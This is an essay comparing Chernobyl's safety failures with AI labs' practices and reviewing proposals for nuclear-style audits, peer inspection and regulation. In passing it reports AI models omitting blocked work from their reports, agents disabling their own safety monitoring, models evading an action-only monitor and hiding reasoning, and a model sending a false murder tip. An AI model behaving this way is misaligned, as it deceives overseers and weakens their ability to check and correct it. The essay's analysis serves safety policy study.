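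Businesses that build products on an AI model are in roughly the same position as the plant operators, because they run a system that someone else designed and have limited means of examining it. But they get more information than the operators did, since system cards are public and Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document capabilities and limitations for these businesses.

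A business must still change its practices in response to a warning, which the Soviet plants failed to do after the 1984 letter. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. The company added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduced these omissions. But a business that builds its own agent on the same model may have to notice the warning and write its own instructions. If it does not, its staff may believe the agent has finished a job when it has not.

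Like Cherkashov's limit on withdrawn rods, this remedy leaves the flaw in place and relies on instructions to contain it. OpenAI at least tested and used its instructions. It is not publicly known how many of its customers have done the same. The problem also extends beyond customers, as the misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing contractor showed.

### Yudkowsky's argument that AI labs are below Chernobyl's standard

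Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, argued in January 2025 that AI labs do not meet even the standard of Chernobyl. He said the Chernobyl operators had a clear 15-rod rule, which they ignored, whereas AI labs have no operating rulebook at all. He also argued that the labs have no theory of how their systems fail, that they start checking only after training, and that an AI system may falsify the indicators its developers rely on.

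The premise about rulebooks is the weakest because it overrates the rule at Chernobyl and underrates those at the labs. The Chernobyl rule was contradictory, slow to check and never explained as a safety limit. By the end of 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI had both published safety frameworks setting out which capabilities would be dangerous and which safeguards those capabilities would require. Both companies still apply them. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for biological risk, and OpenAI has given its newest models its "Critical" rating for cybersecurity.

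A weaker version of Yudkowsky's point still holds. The frameworks deal more with what a model could help people do than with which warning signs should make staff halt a training run. INSAG's criticism that Soviet procedures had too little basis in safety analysis also applies to the frameworks, because companies have no theory for working out exactly where to set a threshold.

His point about theory is stronger. Soviet physicists understood reactors well enough to foresee the scram problem in 1983 and to identify it as the cause within a week of the accident. AI developers often cannot explain a failure even afterwards. When OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened its safety monitoring, it said it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. Anthropic had the same difficulty with Mythos 5. The Soviet designers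 did not always use their theory well, though. They originally calculated that an RBMK would shut itself down if it lost all its cooling water, but later calculations showed that the reaction would run away.

Anthropic now checks the environments in which its models train, so some checks now start before training ends. Start-up tests at Chernobyl's Unit 4 revealed a flaw, the positive scram effect, but the plant put the reactor into commercial service anyway. Earlier checks at AI labs will help only if a bad result can delay a model.

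Evidence for the last premise, about falsified indicators, has grown since Yudkowsky wrote. The RBMK's instruments were poor, especially at low power, where operators relied mainly on experience and intuition. But an AI model, unlike a reactor, can change its behaviour because someone is measuring it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. Recent models told to escape weak simulated test environments more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions.

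In the last two cases, the institute had asked for the behaviour, so the results show that models are capable of it but not whether they do it unprompted. That capability is still a serious problem for anyone relying on the indicators. The institute also found that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

### Chicago Pile-1

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use an older reactor to argue that understanding matters more than visible precautions. Their essay *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In December 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi started the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in a pile of uranium and graphite under the stands of a University of Chicago sports ground. The pile had no containment building, and young men waiting for the military draft had stacked the bricks. Arthur Compton, the physicist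 who hosted the project, did not ask the university's president for permission because the president would have had to refuse.

Nothing went wrong, because Fermi had worked out beforehand what the pile would do. He told his team that withdrawing one control rod another twelve inches would make the radioactivity climb without levelling off. It then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, rising about 16,000-fold, before he shut the pile down. Each generation of neutrons was about 0.06% larger than the last. Fermi knew that the limit Unit 4 later crossed, one β, was at about 0.65%, and he kept the pile far below it.

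Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that "disaster was avoided by understanding, not by safety theater", and that inspectors and handbooks would have helped little if nobody had understood Fermi's reactor. They think AI researchers understand their systems far less well than Fermi understood his. They also concede that Fermi could have been wrong. In 1954, the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the predicted power because its designers had wrongly thought that one form of lithium was inert.

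The example is good evidence that understanding can make up for missing formalities. It is weaker evidence against procedure, because Fermi followed a careful procedure himself. He raised the power in steps, predicted the result and stopped at a limit he had reason to trust. He also both understood the reactor and gave the orders, an advantage no one at Chernobyl had. The Soviet experts who best understood the scram flaw worked in Moscow institutes, and their knowledge did not protect the crew.

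How much safety culture can help therefore depends heavily on what anyone knows about the flaw. Better attitudes and communication could have brought the warnings of 1976 and 1983 to the control room, and they could shorten the delays at OpenAI and Anthropic. They cannot supply a theory of why AI models misbehave, but they can make an organisation admit that it lacks one and act accordingly. An AI lab that followed INSAG's advice to halt a test when it stops going to plan would sometimes have to hold back a model because nobody could explain its behaviour, even if the model had passed every test.

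## Proposals to bring nuclear safety culture and oversight into AI labs

Proposals to borrow from the nuclear industry differ mainly in who would have to act. Some would have managers change how their lab works, while others would bring in outside auditors or have AI companies inspect one another. Another concerns the model and how developers train it.

### Changing a lab's internal culture

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) proposed an early version of the first idea. Each lab would appoint a chief risk officer to review decisions to train or release a model, and set up an internal audit team that reported to the board. Before training a model, the lab would have to make the case that its plan was safe. It would then widen access to the finished model gradually. At least 30% of its research scientists would work on safety.

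The paper also includes a fictional story about how this could fail. A risk officer warns that the next model could help hackers, but the other executives point out that nothing went badly wrong last time. The officer resigns, a non-disparagement agreement keeps them silent, and the company hires a more agreeable replacement.

When David Robinson resigned from OpenAI's safety team, where he led transparency work, he wrote in an October 2026 essay for The Atlantic that the company had "thrived by trial and error" but was now rushing from launch to launch without enough care. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted AI companies to copy the layers of backup and slow planning that stop a single human mistake from causing a nuclear disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems,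 working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring.

That same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it had failed the company's safety tests. This compares well with Chernobyl, where Unit 4 went into service despite what its start-up tests had shown. But a company can act on its test results and still run the tests carelessly. Robinson's complaint was partly about the tests themselves, and one of his examples was OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing.

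In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) doubt that managers can install a safety culture the way they would install an operating system. A lab can appoint an official critic, for example, but experiments on group decisions have found that this kind of dissent has little effect when colleagues see it as a formality. They think it matters more whether the organisation has agreed in advance that a particular concern will decide the outcome.

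Site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running, offers an example of an advance commitment. Engineers and managers agree on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate, and delay new features when a service exceeds it. Executives can often overrule them, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review. Chernobyl also had an advance commitment, the rule to shut down at 15 rods, but the crew faced no immediate consequences for breaking it on 25 April.

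*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that a company can complete every safety process and still have a disaster. Normalization of deviance happens when an organisation comes to accept departures from its own safety rules because nothing has yet gone wrong. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had recorded damage to the rubber seals in its booster rockets on earlier flights, but each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. By the end, those who wanted a delay had to prove that the launch was unsafe. Barkett and colleagues believe that AI companies are drifting in the same way, as each release without a catastrophe makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next.

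Chernobyl is not one of their cases, and it only partly supports them. The rules allowed some of the crew's risky actions, but not running the reactor with such a low rod margin.

Barkett and colleagues want safety staff who can halt a release without being overruled by the managers responsible for shipping it. They also want companies to answer safety objections in writing. They concede that their evidence is also consistent with AI companies learning under difficult conditions. They also concede that people in AI are more aware of such risks than people at NASA or Boeing were. To distinguish this explanation from their own, they suggest that future researchers check whether companies revise their safety policies in response to new safety findings or to competitors' moves.

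### Production pressure without competitors

Hendrycks and colleagues use Chernobyl to show that catastrophes can happen "in the absence of external pressures". They describe the plant as a state project that faced no international competition, where a poorly prepared night shift mishandled a test.

Hendrycks and colleagues are partly right about the crew. According to the IAEA's INSAG-7, the operators had little or no experience of controlling a reactor at low power with xenon unevenly spread through its core. Low-power control could require up to 1,000 adjustments an hour. But the day shift knew no more about the scram flaw than they did. Later in their paper, Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the design flaws and poor procedures, and suggest that a questioning attitude during the test might have prevented the explosion. But once the power had collapsed that night, a scram was probably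 already dangerous. The designers were in a much better position to ask the right questions, and had years to do so.

The claim about pressure is wrong. The Soviet nuclear industry had no commercial rivals, but INSAG-7 blamed a regulator "unable to counter pressures for production". Kroll and colleagues cite research that traces the industry's neglect of hazards to the Politburo's demands for faster construction. They also say that the plant delayed the test to help factories meet end-of-quarter quotas, which is doubtful because the delay was on 25 April, early in the quarter.

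Chernobyl is therefore poor evidence against the view that the AI race causes unsafe decisions. It does show that ending the race might not be enough, because pressure for results from a government can be as strong as pressure from a market. This matters for proposals to let a single international laboratory build the most powerful models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several of these proposals. Its own proposed treaty would not exempt such a laboratory from oversight, which seems wise given the Soviet record.

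### Outside audits of safety culture

IAEA teams assess safety culture at nuclear facilities by reading documents and interviewing staff. The teams want to learn what employees think about safety, how well they understand the risks, how people communicate and where the organisation spends its resources. Scholefield and colleagues propose an international treaty that would require similar audits of AI developers.

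The treaty would cover any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Government AI safety institutes would test the model during its development, with some access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors could examine the developer's security, risk management and safety culture. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the country would have to make the developer pause. According to the proposal, the treaty would be effective only if both the United States and China joined.

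A visit that relied on paperwork would probably have missed the problems at Chernobyl. Auditors would have seen an approved test programme and a safety report that listed no violations. Interviews might have revealed how operators misunderstood the rod margin, but only to auditors who understood it correctly. INSAG found that Soviet regulations already contained many of the requirements of a safety culture, but that nobody enforced them.

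Auditors can also become too close to the companies they inspect. Barkett and colleagues point to the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner model that had two crashes, one in 2018 and one in 2019. Boeing employees had done much of the safety certification for the US aviation regulator, and the regulator's managers overruled its engineers who raised concerns. For AI, Barkett and colleagues want evaluators who do not depend on developers for money or access, and who can publish their findings.

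Auditors would also have difficulty deciding what to measure, because AI has no agreed equivalent of the numerical goal that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has for reactors. The NRC's goal is that the chance of core damage should be below one in 10,000 per year, and engineers can estimate that chance from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. Scholefield and colleagues note that rewording a test can significantly change a model's score, and that the UK AI Security Institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

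Training computation can at least be measured, but it is only a rough guide to danger. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set thresholds for regulating models that range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold difference. A precise number can also be misleading, as the rod margin was at Chernobyl.

### Inspection by other companies

AI companies could start inspecting one another without waiting for a treaty. In the October 2026 opinion article *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj calls the largest AI companies "hostages of one another". If one releases a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, others may take it as permission to do the same. He considers government regulation essential, but thinks the companies could act sooner by following the nuclear industry's example of self-regulation.

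The US example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that inspects nuclear plants and shares information about their operation. Electricity companies created it after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, to supplement the work of government regulators (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it, and the country has not had a nuclear accident since, according to an excerpt published by the Society of Environmental Journalists under the same title. That record is encouraging, but INPO does not deserve all the credit, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was inspecting the same plants.

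Nuclear operators from around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989 in response to Chernobyl. It sends staff from other plants to review a member's plant, and circulates incident reports. This addressed a cause of the accident, since the Chernobyl staff had never learned the lessons of the earlier accident at the Leningrad plant. A 1982 fuel failure at Chernobyl's own Unit 1 had also pointed to major weaknesses but, like the Leningrad accident, led to few changes.

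One AI company learned informally from another in 2026, when OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Regular exchanges between companies might have uncovered the problem sooner. But US utilities traditionally served separate regions and had little to lose by showing each other their plants, whereas AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their methods.

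Peer inspection also worked in the nuclear industry partly because a regulator could shut plants down. In 1987 the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. According to *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's study of INPO, the institute had pressed the plant's owner to improve for years with little success.

US reactor operators also share penalties. If an accident costs more than the plant's insurance covers, federal law makes the operators of all the other reactors contribute. AI companies have no such arrangement. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argued that a single AI disaster could set back the whole American industry, much as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power. That penalty would be shared but uncertain, and a company may still gamble that a rival will take the blame. Kroll and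 colleagues conclude that when safety conflicts with both a company's short-term and long-term interests, only an outside force such as regulation can constrain it.

Camacho reported in April 2026 that several nuclear start-ups were reluctant to join even INPO. New companies are also entering AI, and a voluntary inspectorate could do little about one that chose not to join.

### Building safety into the model

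Developers usually train a language model in two stages. They first teach it to predict text from an enormous collection, which gives it most of its abilities, and then train it further to behave well. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) proposes teaching values from the beginning of the first stage. Existing models would rewrite the training text as the experiences of a single narrator, who would learn simple things before complex ones. For example, an encyclopedia article on forestry might become a conversation with a grandfather who also teaches care for the land. The researchers expect this to make a model's values much harder to separate from its skills, and so harder for a malicious user to remove.

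They compare current models to early reactors, whose designers relied on external safety devices to contain weaknesses in the design. They say engineers learned from Chernobyl that this was not enough and that reactors had to be safe by design. INSAG did recommend in 1986 that designs be as resistant as possible to operator error. But at Unit 4 the main safety device, the emergency shutdown system, was itself part of the flawed design.

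The Soviet authorities kept the other RBMKs and modified them. According to INSAG-7, they installed up to 90 extra absorbers in a core to weaken the effect of steam, made emergency shutdown faster and introduced a two-key system for bypassing emergency protection. These changes corrected an existing design, which is more like the later stage of AI training than the fresh start that Aydin and colleagues propose.

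Their plan is a sketch, with no experiment to show that it works. Nobody can yet calculate which values a model will absorb from a body of text, the way physicists can calculate whether losing water will speed up or slow down a reactor. The plan also assumes that the models rewriting the text will behave well as long as nobody is trying to manipulate them. That is doubtful after the events of 2026, when Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its false murder tip during routine work for Anthropic, with no malicious user involved. Aydin and colleagues accept that their method may not solve the problem alone, and suggest using it as an extra layer of protection.

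Kroll and colleagues object to looking for safety inside the model at all. They argue that accidents arise from how people, incentives and technology interact, and that a system made of safe parts can still be unsafe. They accept the organisational lessons of past disasters but reject the idea of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, which they think distracts from how real systems cause harm.

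Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents support the first part of this argument, since they began with a misunderstanding between two organisations. They are harder to reconcile with the second part. Newer models behaved much better than Mythos 5 in a simulation of one exercise, so the choice of model mattered as well as the organisation around it.

Kroll and colleagues also understate what the crew did at Chernobyl. They write that investigators found no deviation from procedure, but INSAG-7 upheld the charges about the rod margin and the altered test. INSAG saw technical as well as organisational causes, writing that, "most importantly", the reactor's physical characteristics had made its instability possible. An AI lab can likewise have both a poor safety culture and a dangerous model, and fixing one would not fix the other.

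### The cost of strict rules, and pressure to loosen them

Some critics think nuclear regulation is a bad example because it held back a useful technology. In *We Need More Three Mile Islands* (2024), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, Béliveau blamed "regulatory overreach" and noted that China had 25 reactors under construction in July 2024 while the United States had none. He also argued that the American industry did not owe its safety to these rules. He counted one other accident between 1957 and Three Mile Island, in which three workers died, while 4,860 people died in coal mines over the same period.

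The lack of construction is a real drawback, though regulation may not be its only cause. The early safety record is weaker evidence, because a federal agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, was already regulating reactors in those years. The commission also promoted nuclear power. Allison Macfarlane, a former head of the NRC, explains in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *How the Trump Administration Is Reshaping Nuclear Oversight* that this conflict of interest led to the commission's break-up in 1975. The Soviet Union kept a similar arrangement until 1984.

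The AI industry's demand for electricity is putting pressure on nuclear regulation. AI companies want an additional five to 50 gigawatts of power by 2028 and see nuclear energy as a source, according to *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, AI Now Institute, 2025). The report finds that efforts to speed up nuclear power for AI are undermining the rules that keep it safe. It also criticises plans to use generative AI in licensing nuclear plants, saying they oversimplify the process and create risks of their own. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) describes technology companies pushing for a nuclear revival while federal regulators lose money and staff. AI labs that want to learn from nuclear regulators may therefore belong to an industry that is helping to weaken them.

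### Oversight in late 2026

INSAG-7 called for a nuclear regulator that was independent, well funded, backed by the government and able to enforce its decisions. The United States has some of this power over AI but has not set it out in clear rules. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

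That same month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its AI testing framework. Officials have therefore shown that they can stop a model, whereas the Soviet nuclear regulator could rarely stop a reactor. But outsiders cannot tell what a model must do to pass, or whether officials apply the same test to every company.

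On 29 September, several technology companies also joined a voluntary White House accord, promising strong internal controls, independent external audits and board supervision. Donald Trump called it "morally binding". Steinbock (2026) objects in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks* that the accord has no effective means of enforcement. Its audits, as described, resemble those in the treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, but the treaty would oblige governments to pause a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

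The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is closer to the information-sharing among nuclear operators. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google and Meta did not sign, nor did the United States or China, the two countries that Scholefield and colleagues consider essential to a treaty.
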